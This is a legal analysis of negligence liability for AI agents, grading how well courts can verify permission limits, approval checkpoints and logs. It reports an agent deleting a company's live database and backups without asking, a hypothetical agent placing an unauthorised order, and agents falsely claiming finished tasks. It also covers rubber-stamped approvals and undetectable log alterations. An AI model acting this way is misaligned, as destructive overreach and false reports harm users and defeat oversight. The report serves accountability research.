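# Which AI agent safety precautions can a court verify?

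## What a court has to find out about a precaution

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps with limited human direction. It can search files, write and run code, use login keys and call outside services, so its errors can destroy or expose things that belong to other people. Someone harmed by an agent in the United States will most likely sue for negligence and have to show that the developer (the company that trained and released the model) or the deployer (the company that put an agent built on that model to work) took less than reasonable care. The outcome depends on what the court can learn about the defendant's precautions, meaning anything the company did to reduce the chance or size of harm. A court can confirm some precautions from records but can only infer others.

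An accident in April 2026 illustrates the difficulty. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which relies on the account of the founder, Jer Crane. Rental firms lost reservations, and some could find no record of the customers arriving to pick up cars. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* reports that the agent had been working on a routine task and did not ask for confirmation. PocketOS got its data back two days later. Crane wrote that the company had contacted lawyers.

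Suppose one of the rental firms sued everyone involved. The judge would have to decide whether PocketOS took reasonable care when it let the agent hold credentials that could erase live data and backups together. The judge might well be able to decide that from a settings page and an access log. The judge would also have to decide whether Anthropic had tested hard enough for a tendency to run destructive commands unasked. The evidence on that is scattered through months of internal work that no outsider saw. The agent's apology included the words "I guessed instead of verifying", but a court could learn little from it about how carefully anyone had built, tested or configured the system.

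### The elements of negligence and the burden of proof

A plaintiff in negligence must establish a duty of care, a breach of that duty, harm, and a causal link between the breach and the harm. Duty is seldom hard to establish when an agent injures people or damages property, because everyone owes a general duty to take reasonable care to avoid such harm (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*). It could be harder for the rental firms to establish, because courts recognise a duty to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. Much would depend on whether the judge regarded the vanished bookings as damaged property or as lost income.

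Breach is the finding that the defendant took less than reasonable care. California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, leaves the meaning of reasonable care almost entirely open. Jurors must decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation.

Causation is hard to prove because the plaintiff has to connect her injury to the careless part of the defendant's conduct. It is not enough that the defendant's model injured her and that the defendant was also careless. If the defendant did too little safety testing, she must show that more testing would have prevented the accident, for instance because the developer would have held the model back or added a safeguard. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability for advanced AI, considers this a serious barrier to negligence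 suits. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often relaxed the proof of causation where the ordinary rule would shut out a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, and that they do so more readily when the evidence of breach is strong. If he is right, the outcome depends even more on whether the plaintiff can prove breach.

The plaintiff must prove each element. She must first produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find in her favour, or the judge will end the case. She must then persuade the jury that her account is more likely true than not. If the evidence on breach is missing or evenly balanced, the defendant wins, though courts can infer breach from plainly faulty behaviour.

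In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a pending California case, the argument about breach has quickly become an argument about the company's internal work. The estate of a teenager who died by suicide alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation of its chatbot model GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, that the model passed, and that it publishes a scorecard of the results. Both accounts could be true. A scorecard can establish that a company ran certain tests and got certain results, but a jury would need more than that to decide whether a reasonably careful developer would have kept testing. The case concerns a chatbot, not an agent, but an injured rental firm would face the same problem in a claim against Anthropic.

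### The Hand formula

Judges and economists have a standard way of saying when a precaution was due. It takes its name from Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* in 1947. Write B for the burden of the precaution (its cost), P for the reduction in the probability of an accident that it would bring about, and L for the loss if the accident happens. Reasonable care requires the precaution if

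B < P × L.

*A Fundamental Error in the Law of Torts* (Shavell, 2018) illustrates the formula with a firm that uses explosives. A safety barrier would cost $1,000 and cut the expected harm to neighbours from $20,000 to $15,000. Expected harm is the probability of an accident multiplied by its size, so these figures would fit a $100,000 accident whose probability the barrier lowers from 20% to 15%. Reasonable care requires the barrier because spending $1,000 saves $5,000 of expected harm. It does not require a second barrier, which would also cost $1,000 but save only another $500. The last column of the table below adds the cost of the barriers to the expected harm, and reasonable care is the level of precaution in the row with the smallest sum.

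| Barriers built | Cost to the firm | Expected harm remaining | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| One | $1,000 | $15,000 | $16,000 |
| Two | $2,000 | $14,500 | $16,500 |

If the court sets the standard at one barrier, the firm has every reason to comply. It pays $1,000 for the barrier and owes nothing for accidents that happen anyway, whereas going without one would be negligent and expose it to $20,000 of expected liability. To apply this standard, the court needs to know the cost of the barrier, its effect on the probability of an accident, the size of the likely loss, and whether the firm built it. Judges and juries seldom have all of this information, so they rely on substitutes. van der Merwe and colleagues list precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs, and note that courts treat a failure to follow customary safety practice as strong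 evidence of negligence. These substitutes work best in industries old enough to have settled customs.

### Strict liability, and which rule applies to AI developers

Under strict liability the defendant pays for the harm it causes, however much care it took. The blasting firm would then use the same table to choose its barriers. It expects to pay $20,000 in damages with no barrier, $16,000 in construction and damages together with one, and $16,500 with two. It therefore builds one, and no judge has to find out what a barrier costs or how well it works. On Shavell's account, the court needs to know only the magnitude of the harm. He expressly sets causation aside, but a real court could not. The rental firm would still have to prove that this agent, rather than a careless employee, wiped the data.

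Negligence and strict liability also differ in who bears the harm that remains after reasonable care. Once the firm has built the single barrier, $15,000 of expected harm remains, which the neighbours bear under negligence and the firm bears under strict liability. This is why Hawthorne, a practising lawyer, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

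Ordinary negligence is currently the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers in the United States, according to Ramakrishnan. The Indian Express, reporting legal experts' views on rogue agents in August 2026, also expected civil suits to depend on negligence. Courts reserve strict liability for uncommon activities that remain highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and blasting is the textbook case. Frontier AI development might conceivably qualify, but judges have been slow to add activities to this category, and it becomes harder to argue that frontier development is uncommon as more companies build capable models.

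The other candidate is products liability, a separate body of rules for defective products, some of which impose strict liability. Whether an AI model counts as a product is unsettled. A federal trial court in Florida held in 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, that a chatbot does, while a California court held in 2023 that social media platforms do not. No state court has clearly resolved the question for software in general. A ruling that models are products would not remove the problem of proof either, because several of the main tests for a defect weigh risks against costs much as the Hand formula does. Products liability also would not cover an agent that a developer uses only inside its own company.

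California's Assembly Bill 316 bars a company that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care, and the dispute is then about its precautions.

### Care that courts cannot police

Shavell's case for strict liability starts from this dependence on information. A driver can take care by watching her speed, checking her mirrors, scanning the road ahead and choosing a safe route, and a blasting firm can build barriers, train its workers and warn the neighbours. Under strict liability an injurer has reason to take all of these precautions, because each lowers the damages she expects to pay, but under negligence she has a legal reason to take only those that a court can effectively police. In Shavell's example, a driver who must pay for any harm she causes might generally avoid texting at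 the wheel, whereas under negligence she might often text, believing that nobody could easily prove it afterwards.

Shavell distinguishes between a court that makes a mistake when it considers a precaution and a court that lacks the information to consider the precaution at all. A mistake might be overestimating the precaution's cost or misjudging how fast a car was going. Shavell describes three ways a court can lack the information.

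*The court cannot observe how much care the defendant took.* A court could in principle say how often drivers should check their mirrors, but no one can establish how often a particular driver did. The same problem can arise with the depth of a developer's propensity testing (testing what a model tends to do when given the chance, as opposed to what it is able to do). Two companies may each truthfully report that they tested for destructive behaviour, even if one had engineers invent difficult situations for weeks and the other ran a stock set of prompts in an afternoon.

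*The court does not know that a type of care exists.* Shavell imagines a new test that a blasting firm could have used to predict dangers. A plaintiff who has never heard of the test will not accuse the firm of omitting it, and the judge will not raise it either. Much AI safety research stays inside the companies that do it, so the best available precaution may be one that only a few employees know about.

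*The court knows too little about costs and benefits to set a standard.* Shavell's example here is the driver's choice of route. The court knows which route she took and that there were others, but it would need accident rates and traffic for each to decide which was reasonable, and it will probably decline to guess. Suppose it came out that Anthropic had considered a change to its training data that might have made Claude more cautious about deleting files. A jury would have to estimate how much the change would have lowered the risk and how much less useful it would have made Claude, when the company's own engineers might disagree on both.

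The published version of the article, *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), replaces the texting driver in its introduction with a construction firm that has an old crane. Under negligence, the firm might not buy a safer crane because it knows that evidence of a clear need for one would be hard to produce. Texting is obviously careless but hard to prove, whereas anyone can see the old crane and the difficulty is showing that keeping it was unreasonable. Better records would help prove the texting but would do little to show that the firm should have replaced the crane.

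Ramakrishnan thinks that scholars have exaggerated the trouble that opaque AI models make for courts. In suits over car design, he points out, judges look at the manufacturer's policies, its deliberate decisions about release and the accident record of the model line. He says they can't be required to decode a neural network, just as they can't be required to explain the neuroscience of a careless driver. That seems right, but Shavell's gaps concern what people did and could have done, and a court still has to find that out even if it never looks inside the AI model.

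Weil extends the third gap, arguing that when harm comes from behaviour that current science can neither predict nor prevent, there is no reasonable precaution that a court could name. Ramakrishnan answers that the court could then fault the decision to release the model at all. Courts have similarly held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. Under this approach, the plaintiff doesn't have to name a missing safeguard, but she does have to show how large the remaining risk was, or should have appeared to the developer, on the day of release. For that she needs the developer's own testing.

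The underlying idea is much older than the economics. In *The Common Law* (1881), Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a US Supreme Court justice, discussed *Rylands v. Fletcher*, the English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir burst through an abandoned shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mines. The House of Lords made the owner pay even though he was not at fault. Holmes saw a practical reason for such a rule. He wrote that there is "a limit to the nicety of inquiry which is possible in a trial", so the safest way to secure care may be to place the risk on whoever decides what precautions to take.

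### Observable and verifiable

Economists who study contracts call a fact *observable* if the parties to a contract can see it, and *verifiable* if a party can also prove it to a court. A restaurant and its fish supplier may both know that Tuesday's delivery was poor. But if neither could prove it to a judge six months later, a clause that cuts the price for poor fish is of little use to the restaurant. The two will have to rely on something else, such as the supplier's wish to keep the customer.

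The contrast is starker in accidents between strangers. The restaurant at least saw the fish, but the victim of an accident usually saw nothing of the defendant's care, and often only the defendant did. Shavell writes of care that a court is "unable to observe", but "unable to verify" is more accurate. The texting driver knows that she was texting, and she is protected as long as no one else finds out.

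A precaution is verifiable if someone can prove to a court, at acceptable cost, whether it was taken. The defendant's own knowledge is not enough. Verifiability depends partly on the precaution and partly on the circumstances. Texting while driving is far easier to prove if the phone company keeps timed records that a court can order it to hand over, although the driver's conduct is the same. Cost matters too. If reconstructing how a developer tested its model takes several expert witnesses and a year of document review, a plaintiff with a claim worth hundreds of millions may pay for the work, but a car rental firm that lost a weekend's bookings will not.

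## Four questions for grading a precaution

How well a court could verify a precaution depends on what exactly the precaution is. "Spending controls" is too vague to grade, because a company could have excellent controls of one kind and none of another. "A $25,000 limit on any single order" is narrow enough. Once the precaution has a narrow name, its grade comes from answering four questions:

1. Did the defendant take it at all?
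2. How much of it did the defendant take, and how well?
3. How much was due?
4. Would it have prevented this harm?

This grading scheme is original to this report, and courts do not use it. But its four questions follow what a plaintiff must prove in a negligence case, and they cover the three gaps in a court's information that Shavell describes.

Suppose a furniture retailer pays a purchasing service to keep its warehouse stocked, and the service uses an AI agent built on another company's model. The agent is authorised to reorder routine stock. It misreads a sales forecast as an instruction and places an unauthorised order for $400,000 of sofas, which the supplier will not take back. The retailer sues both the purchasing service (the deployer) and the model's developer.

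The retailer has lost only money, so it might fail to establish a duty of care. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) notes that a minority of courts allow recovery for purely economic loss if they can limit it in some identifiable way. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty of care to economic injury when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious human wrongdoing, but an honest misreading of a forecast might not qualify. This example assumes that the court finds a duty anyway.

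### The untaken precaution

Plaintiffs have to name precautions too. An *untaken precaution* is the specific thing the defendant should have done but did not. Mark Grady finds in *The American Negligence Rule* (2019) that courts, and therefore litigants, have focused on untaken precautions since early in the history of modern negligence law. Massachusetts' model jury instruction, *General Negligence and Causation* (2025), opens with the plaintiff's claim that the defendant was negligent, followed by a blank for the conduct at issue.

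In *Carroll Towing*, the source of the Hand formula, Judge Hand faulted a barge owner for one specific omission rather than for general carelessness. The barge broke loose in New York Harbor one January afternoon while its attendant, or bargee, was ashore. Hand held that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during the working hours of daylight, and he left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

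The plaintiff chooses which omitted precaution to put before the court. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), which Grady discusses, a power line broke in a storm and touched a telephone wire, and a woman using the telephone suffered trauma from the loud noise. She argued that the power company should have insulated its line or hung a mesh basket beneath it. The New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected both precautions because either would have kept a broken line live and made it more likely to electrocute someone in the street. The court accepted that some other worthwhile precaution might have existed, but she had the burden of proposing and proving one.

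A plaintiff who can't name any precaution will usually lose before trial, unless the court can infer carelessness from the kind of accident. In a Tennessee case against Home Depot, the parents of an injured boy could not identify what had cut him or what the store could have done about it. The court ruled for Home Depot without a trial.

So a precaution that nobody outside the company can name will rarely reach a court. The retailer's lawyer can think of a spending cap without knowing anything about AI, since businesses routinely limit what an employee may order. She is much less likely to think of a particular change to the developer's training data, and even if she did, she might leave it out because she would have to prove it. The lawsuit would then be about the cap, even if the training change would have been cheaper and more effective.

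### Answering the questions

One question is whether the defendant took the precaution at all. A court can answer it most easily when software keeps a record either way. If a settings page has a field for a spending limit, for example, an empty field is evidence that there was no limit. Other precautions leave a record only if someone documents them, so a missing record may mean that nobody took the precaution or that nobody documented it. Shavell's unknown types of care belong under this question.

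The question of how much care the defendant took, and how well, covers both Shavell's driver who may or may not have checked her mirrors and the driver whose speed a court gets wrong. Grady separates *durable* precautions, which a defendant buys or sets up once, such as a fire escape, from *nondurable* ones, which someone has to keep repeating, such as inspecting it. A spending cap is durable, so a court can read its amount from a single record. If a manager is supposed to scrutinise each order, the court needs to know what she did every time, and a column of approvals looks the same whether she read the orders or clicked through them.

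To decide how much care was due, a court has to weigh cost against risk, and Shavell thinks it will decline to do so when it knows too little about either. This is much easier with a benchmark, which can be a statute, a contract term, an industry custom, a published standard or the defendant's own written rule, as long as it existed before the harm. AI developers have few benchmarks. Choi points out that software experts have argued for years over what counts as reasonable development practice, and that the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment. He sees some hope of agreement, because AI developers are few and use similar methods. But someone has to find out which precautions are worth their cost, and Hemel (2016) argues in *Tort Law as a Public Good* that no single firm may have enough incentive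 to do so, even if everyone in the industry behaves rationally.

A benchmark has to predate the harm because the court judges a defendant's precautions by what the defendant could have known at the time. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co.* (1856), ice sealed the plugs of a new hydrant system during an exceptionally cold winter, and the plaintiff's house flooded. Clearing the ice would have cost almost nothing, but the court did not require it because nobody had enough experience of such a system in such weather to know that it would help. By the same reasoning, a test for unauthorised spending that researchers publish next year would not show that a developer was careless this year.

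The causation element is whether the precaution would have prevented the harm, which the court judges by looking back from the accident. Shavell sets this element aside. Grady (2013), in *Causation and Foreseeability*, imagines a driver who hits a child while going 45 miles an hour through a school zone. If the car left a 90-foot skid mark, the court can conclude that a driver at a proper speed would have stopped in time. If the child jumped out from behind a bush right in front of the car, a careful driver would have hit the child too, and the speeding driver will usually escape liability. Grady argues that strict liability has no equivalent question because the plaintiff does not have to allege an untaken precaution. The court only has to decide whether the harm fell within the risk for which the defendant is strictly liable.

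An answer to any of the four questions is only as reliable as the evidence for it. A grader should find out who holds the evidence, whether it dates from before the harm, whether anyone could have altered it, and what an expert would charge to check it. In *Carroll Towing*, the court found that the bargee had made up his explanation for being absent. The expert's fee matters because some claims cannot proceed without expert testimony. Grady lists the lack of it among the common reasons judges rule for defendants before trial.

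### The three grades

The grade depends on the answers to the first three questions.

| Grade | Did the defendant take it? | How much, and how well? | How much was due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readily verified | Records settle it | Records settle it | A benchmark exists |
| Partly verified | Records settle it | Records do not settle it | A benchmark may or may not exist |
| Inferred only | The answer rests on outcomes or the defendant's word | Same difficulty | A benchmark may or may not exist |

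A precaution also counts as partly verified when records establish whether and to what extent the defendant took it, but no benchmark exists for the court to judge whether that was enough.

Causation does not affect the grade, because it depends on the accident as much as on the precaution. The same cap might stop one bad order but not the next. Causation can still decide the case, so a grader should record the answer to that question alongside the grade.

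A high grade means that a court could establish the facts, but the defendant may still win. Grady cites a Vermont case in which the jury could excuse a grocery store for having no anti-slip runners in its produce section, even though the store's own safety standards called for them. A defendant that meets a benchmark can also still be liable. Choi notes that a defendant that follows industry practice can be negligent if the whole industry takes too little care.

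### Grading the missing spending cap

The retailer alleges that the purchasing service should have capped single orders at $25,000. The purchasing software's settings history shows that no cap existed on the night of the order. The service holds this record, and the software vendor probably has a copy. Even if an administrator added a cap the next morning, a history that customers cannot edit would show the date of the change. An expert might need an afternoon to confirm this.

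The same record shows that the service did not take the precaution at all. Suppose the service's contract with the retailer required its human buyers to get a signature for any order above $25,000. The court could use that rule as a benchmark and ask why the agent had no such limit.

The Hand formula supports the same conclusion on modest assumptions. If an order like this one had a 1% chance of happening in a given year and the cap would have prevented it, the cap would save 1% of $400,000, or $4,000 a year in expected harm. If setting up the cap and waiting for signatures on the occasional large order would cost $500 a year, the burden is well below the saving, so reasonable care required the cap. A court can readily verify that the cap was missing.

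The cap would also have stopped this purchase if the agent had bought all the sofas in one order. But forty orders of $10,000 each would all have passed under a $25,000 per-order limit. In that case, the cap would keep its grade, but the retailer would lose on causation and should have pleaded a daily limit instead.

The grade would drop sharply if the software kept no history of its settings. The service might say that it had set a cap and that the agent somehow got around it. If the only evidence on whether a cap had existed were the service's word and the order itself, this simple precaution would be inferred only.

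### Grading the training change

Suppose the retailer also alleges that the developer should have trained the model on examples in which an agent unsure of its authority to spend money stops and asks. The agent's failure to ask is weak evidence that the developer left this training out, since a model that had it would still sometimes fail to ask. The developer's training files would be better evidence, but they may contain millions of examples, none labelled as teaching the model to ask before spending. An outside expert might need weeks with the files and the developer's engineers to work out which examples, if any, teach this. Until someone does that work, a court can judge only from what the agent did and what the developer says, so the training change counts as inferred only.

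It is even harder to determine how much was due. Choi would hold a developer to techniques in common use but not to cutting-edge research that practitioners have not yet established, so the retailer would have to show that this kind of training was already common when the developer released the model. In *Cooley*, the drawbacks of the mesh basket included the danger to pedestrians as well as the price of the mesh. The drawbacks of the training change would likewise include the time every other customer would lose to an agent that keeps stopping to ask about routine orders.

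Causation is harder to prove for training than for the cap. A working cap blocks every order above the limit, whereas training only makes a mistake less likely. Suppose the model would place an unauthorised order on 10 of every 1,000 occasions like this one without the change, and on 6 with it. If the change creates no new failures, it prevents 4 of the 10 bad orders. The chance that it would have prevented this particular order is therefore 40%. That falls short of more likely than not, so the retailer would lose.

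More generally, write p for the failure rate without the change and q for the failure rate with it. The chance that the change would have prevented a given failure is

(p − q) / p,

which is above one half only if q is less than half of p. The retailer has to show that the training would have more than halved the rate of unauthorised orders. A much smaller improvement could satisfy the Hand formula. Preventing 4 bad orders in every 1,000 occasions, at $400,000 each, saves $1,600 of expected harm per occasion, and the change might cost far less than that. The developer could have been careless to leave it out and still win, unless the court relaxed the ordinary proof of causation.

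Few plaintiffs would have figures this clear. Choi expects causation to become difficult to prove when a developer claims that extra safety measures would not have prevented the injury, and the developer is also the party best placed to test that claim by experiment.

### Common grading errors

A precaution plan and its execution should get separate grades, because proof that a plan existed doesn't show that anyone followed it. Suppose the purchasing service has a written policy that a manager reviews every order above $25,000. The document proves that the service had a policy, but the retailer's complaint is that nobody reviewed the sofa order, and only a record made that night could settle whether anyone did. Grady similarly distinguishes a *precaution plan* from a lapse in carrying it out. A surgeon who never counts sponges has no plan, while one who miscounts once has failed to carry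 out a good plan. Courts analyse the two differently. A Georgia court ruled for a nightclub whose staff patted down every customer but missed a weapon that one customer then used in an attack. Grady takes the decision to suggest that a defendant with an elaborate and costly plan should not be liable for every lapse in it.

A grader can also go wrong by grading a whole safety programme at once. The purchasing service might describe its "spending controls" as a cap, a weekly review of orders and a practice of encouraging staff to report odd purchases. A court could readily verify the cap. It could only partly verify the weekly review if calendar entries proved that the meetings took place but not how closely anyone looked at the orders. The only evidence that managers encouraged staff to report odd purchases might be the managers' own word. Giving the whole programme the cap's grade would overstate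 how well a court could verify the other two parts, while giving it the weakest part's grade would hide the fact that the cap is easy to verify.

Finally, deployers and developers can offer different evidence, even when they describe a precaution in the same words. Choi treats careless development and careless use of a finished system as separate grounds for liability. "The agent asks before it spends" could mean that the purchasing service built an approval step into its software, in which case the service will probably have a log of each request and reply. It could also mean that the developer trained the model to ask, in which case the developer has the training records. The purchasing service could produce the developer's product description to show why it believed the model would ask, but it could not prove that the developer had done the training.

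## Permission limits, approval steps and logs

Deployers control an agent mostly through software, which usually keeps records, so permission limits, approval steps and logs are the natural place to look for precautions that a court can verify. Permission limits are close to ideal for this purpose. Approval steps are weaker evidence than they appear to be, and the value of a log depends on who wrote it.

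### Permission scoping

Permission scoping limits the tools, data, accounts and money an agent can use. Access rules list the files the agent may change and the commands it may run. A deployer can restrict credentials, the keys an agent uses to log in to outside services, so that a key for reading a database can't be used to delete it. Spending caps limit how much money the agent can commit, and network limits restrict the outside addresses it can contact. A deployer can also run the agent in a sandbox, an environment that isolates its tools from everything else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

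A configuration history can show what a limit was at the time of the accident, as with the purchasing service's missing spending cap, and it may also show who set it. An expert can also test a limit afterwards, because software applies it the same way every time. She loads the old settings into a test copy, attempts the forbidden action and sees whether the software blocks it. In the PocketOS case, she would start with the rights attached to the key that the agent used. If the cloud provider issued the key, its records might show those rights without any help from PocketOS.

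Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that configuration shows what an agent could do, and only a record of the run shows what it did. This limitation matters little when the plaintiff complains that the agent could do too much, but it matters more when the defendant claims that the agent stayed within its limits.

Settings can also look stricter than they are. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users write rules for which commands it may run without asking. A rule that covers only Python programs still permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, send data or do almost anything else. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5% of active users of the command-line version had a rule allowing any command by June 2026, and another 43% had a rule like the Python one. A judge reading the settings page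 would probably need an expert to explain that the two kinds of rule allow nearly the same things.

The usual test for excessive access is *least privilege*, a long-standing principle of computer security that a program should have only the access its task requires. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, issued a list of the main risks of agentic applications in December 2025, and engineers have turned parts of it into automatic checks for excess access. Zhao ran a combination of five such checks on 1,187 agent configurations. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, the combination scored 0.654, while a rule that called every configuration excessive scored 0.601. This small difference suggests that least privilege is hard to apply, though the comparison comes from Zhao's own benchmark, and the labels it treats as correct come from several methods,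 including a language model's judgment.

Permission scoping is readily verified when the permissions far exceed what the task requires, or when a contract or company rule had already fixed the limit. A court would have little trouble finding permissions excessive if an agent held a key to erase live data and backups while doing a routine task. In other cases, scoping is only partly verified, because the records establish what the limit was but not whether it was tight enough. For example, reasonable people could disagree about what an agent needs in order to "handle my email".

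### Approval checkpoints

An approval checkpoint requires the agent to wait for a person's consent before acting. A typical record contains the request, the approver, the time and the decision, which is enough to prove that the checkpoint existed and that somebody consented.

A logged confirmation may not prove that a person consented. Zhao imagines a firm that claims "a person approves every external email". Its agent emails a document to a press address. The agent's chat window has logged a confirmation under an employee's account, and the mail gateway has logged the delivery. But the firm's authorization server, a separate system that issues formal permissions, holds no permission for that email. The confirmation proves only that the agent's own interface registered a click under that account. A draft internet standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force says such confirmations "do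 not by themselves constitute authorization". A permission on the separate server that named the recipient and the exact attachment would have been much better evidence.

Neither kind of record shows whether the approver thought about the request. Suppose one employee approves 600 requests in an eight-hour shift. That averages 48 seconds per request if she takes no breaks. This figure proves less than it seems to, though a plaintiff's lawyer would show it to the jury. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny actions that an agent proposed. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. The last column of the table shows how long 600 requests would take at each group's median pace.

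| What the volunteer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision | 600 decisions at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 2.7 hours |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 3.9 hours |
| Also the user's instructions and a full history in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 6.4 hours |
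| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 5.5 hours |

An average of 48 seconds does not prove that the employee was careless or that she was careful. People who had the full history decided faster than that, and volunteers with the best interface still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Volunteers with better information clearly made fewer mistakes, although the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Their session lasted only 20 minutes, and an employee on her five-hundredth request of the day would presumably do worse.

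The gaps between individual approvals are more revealing than the average. If the log contains 200 approvals a second apart, nobody read those requests. A long gap is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public projects, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Timestamps alone can't distinguish more thorough review from time spent waiting in a queue. But comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in each person's earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in their latest, which suggests that the submissions were waiting in a queue. Yu and colleagues could not rule out that the agents' code had improved,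 which would have justified approving more of it.

Anthropic measured attention more directly in a study it published in August 2026. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job with an agent. In each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) refused the request. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

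Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where none of their own code was at risk. But the company's data on ordinary use are consistent with the study. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they can evidently refuse when a question seems worth reading. Some requests are also hard to understand. Of 290 reports about agents and users' files, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 partly to prompts that displayed a command without explaining its effect, and 80 to users who had switched the prompts off.

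There is also no settled benchmark for which actions need approval. When reviewers judged the riskiness of 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), they scored 0.52 on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A court can therefore only partly verify approval checkpoints. It can find out whether a checkpoint existed, and often whether it was switched on on the day in question, but it has to infer the quality of the review. A deployer that wanted better evidence could copy Anthropic's method by occasionally putting a fake dangerous request in the queue and recording whether the approver caught it.

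The error rates also create a causation problem for plaintiffs who complain that there was no checkpoint. If real approvers performed like Anthropic's testers, a checkpoint would have stopped the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time, and the plaintiff would lose. On Hossain and colleagues' figures, a checkpoint with a short description would have stopped an unsafe request 45% of the time, which is also less than half. The best interface would have stopped it 76% of the time. A plaintiff would therefore do better to argue that the defendant should have used a particular kind of checkpoint, or an automated check. She could also argue that the court should assume an attentive approver rather than a typical one, though that would ignore the weakness the studies found.

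### Logs

An agent's log can contain kinds of text that differ greatly in reliability. A tool-call record lists the command the agent sent, its exact details and what came back. The agent's own account is what it wrote about its work, such as a progress report or the apology in the PocketOS case. Recorded reasoning is the working text a model generates before it acts.

Only the tool-call record is strong evidence of what happened, because part of it originates outside the model. If a database returned a confirmation that a table had been deleted, that confirmation came from the database. The agent's own account is model output and can be wrong. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. In several cases an agent reported that it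 had finished a task when the system's state contradicted the report, such as claiming to have deleted confidential information that was still accessible. Recorded reasoning may help an investigator find where the agent went wrong, but nothing outside the model confirms that the text describes what produced the action.

One weakness of tool-call records is that the defendant's software usually writes them. The software that runs an agent, called a *harness*, passes the model's commands to the tools and records the results. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen harnesses and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Records can also have gaps without any dishonesty. When a model sent several commands in one reply, the widely used harness SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the commands nor the rejection. Rejections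 for this or one other reason left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 test runs, and nothing in the records revealed them.

A court can't rely on an expert witness to notice such problems by reading the log. Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records and asked people and AI models which records someone had changed. Panels of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the untouched ones. Comparing a record with a second one kept outside the harness worked far better. On a fresh set of runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this method detected 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 untouched records.

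A court will often have a second record to compare with the agent's log, because an agent that harms someone has usually acted on someone else's system. A bank records payments, a cloud provider records deletions, and a supplier keeps its orders. Lawyers should get those records early.

A plaintiff can use an incomplete log against the company more easily than the company can use it to clear itself. One reliable entry can prove that the agent did something forbidden. To prove that the agent never did so, the company needs records that would have captured every instance, and Zhao shows formally that a log under the company's sole control cannot provide that assurance. But if the harmful action is missing from every record, the plaintiff loses, because the plaintiff has the burden of proof.

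#### Tampering and retention

Logs that companies describe as tamper-proof usually use a *hash chain*, in which each entry includes a short digital fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone later edits an entry, the fingerprints no longer match. But nobody can tell from the chain whether the software left out an event or wrote a false entry. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or invent material as it wrote 28 records, and all 28 passed the hash-chain check. A person with full control of the log could also rewrite the entire chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for an authorization system that runs outside the agent's machine, addresses this by letting the operator store the latest fingerprint where nobody can alter it.

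Logs also have to be kept until the lawsuit. In many US states a plaintiff has two or three years to sue for negligence, so a deployer that routinely deletes its logs after 90 days may have none left when it is sued. The duty to preserve evidence generally begins only when a suit is likely. Under the *aiAuthZ* design, a deployer can erase the contents of old entries but keep a record of each decision and its outcome. A court could then confirm that the system allowed a payment on a certain day, but it might not learn the amount or the recipient.

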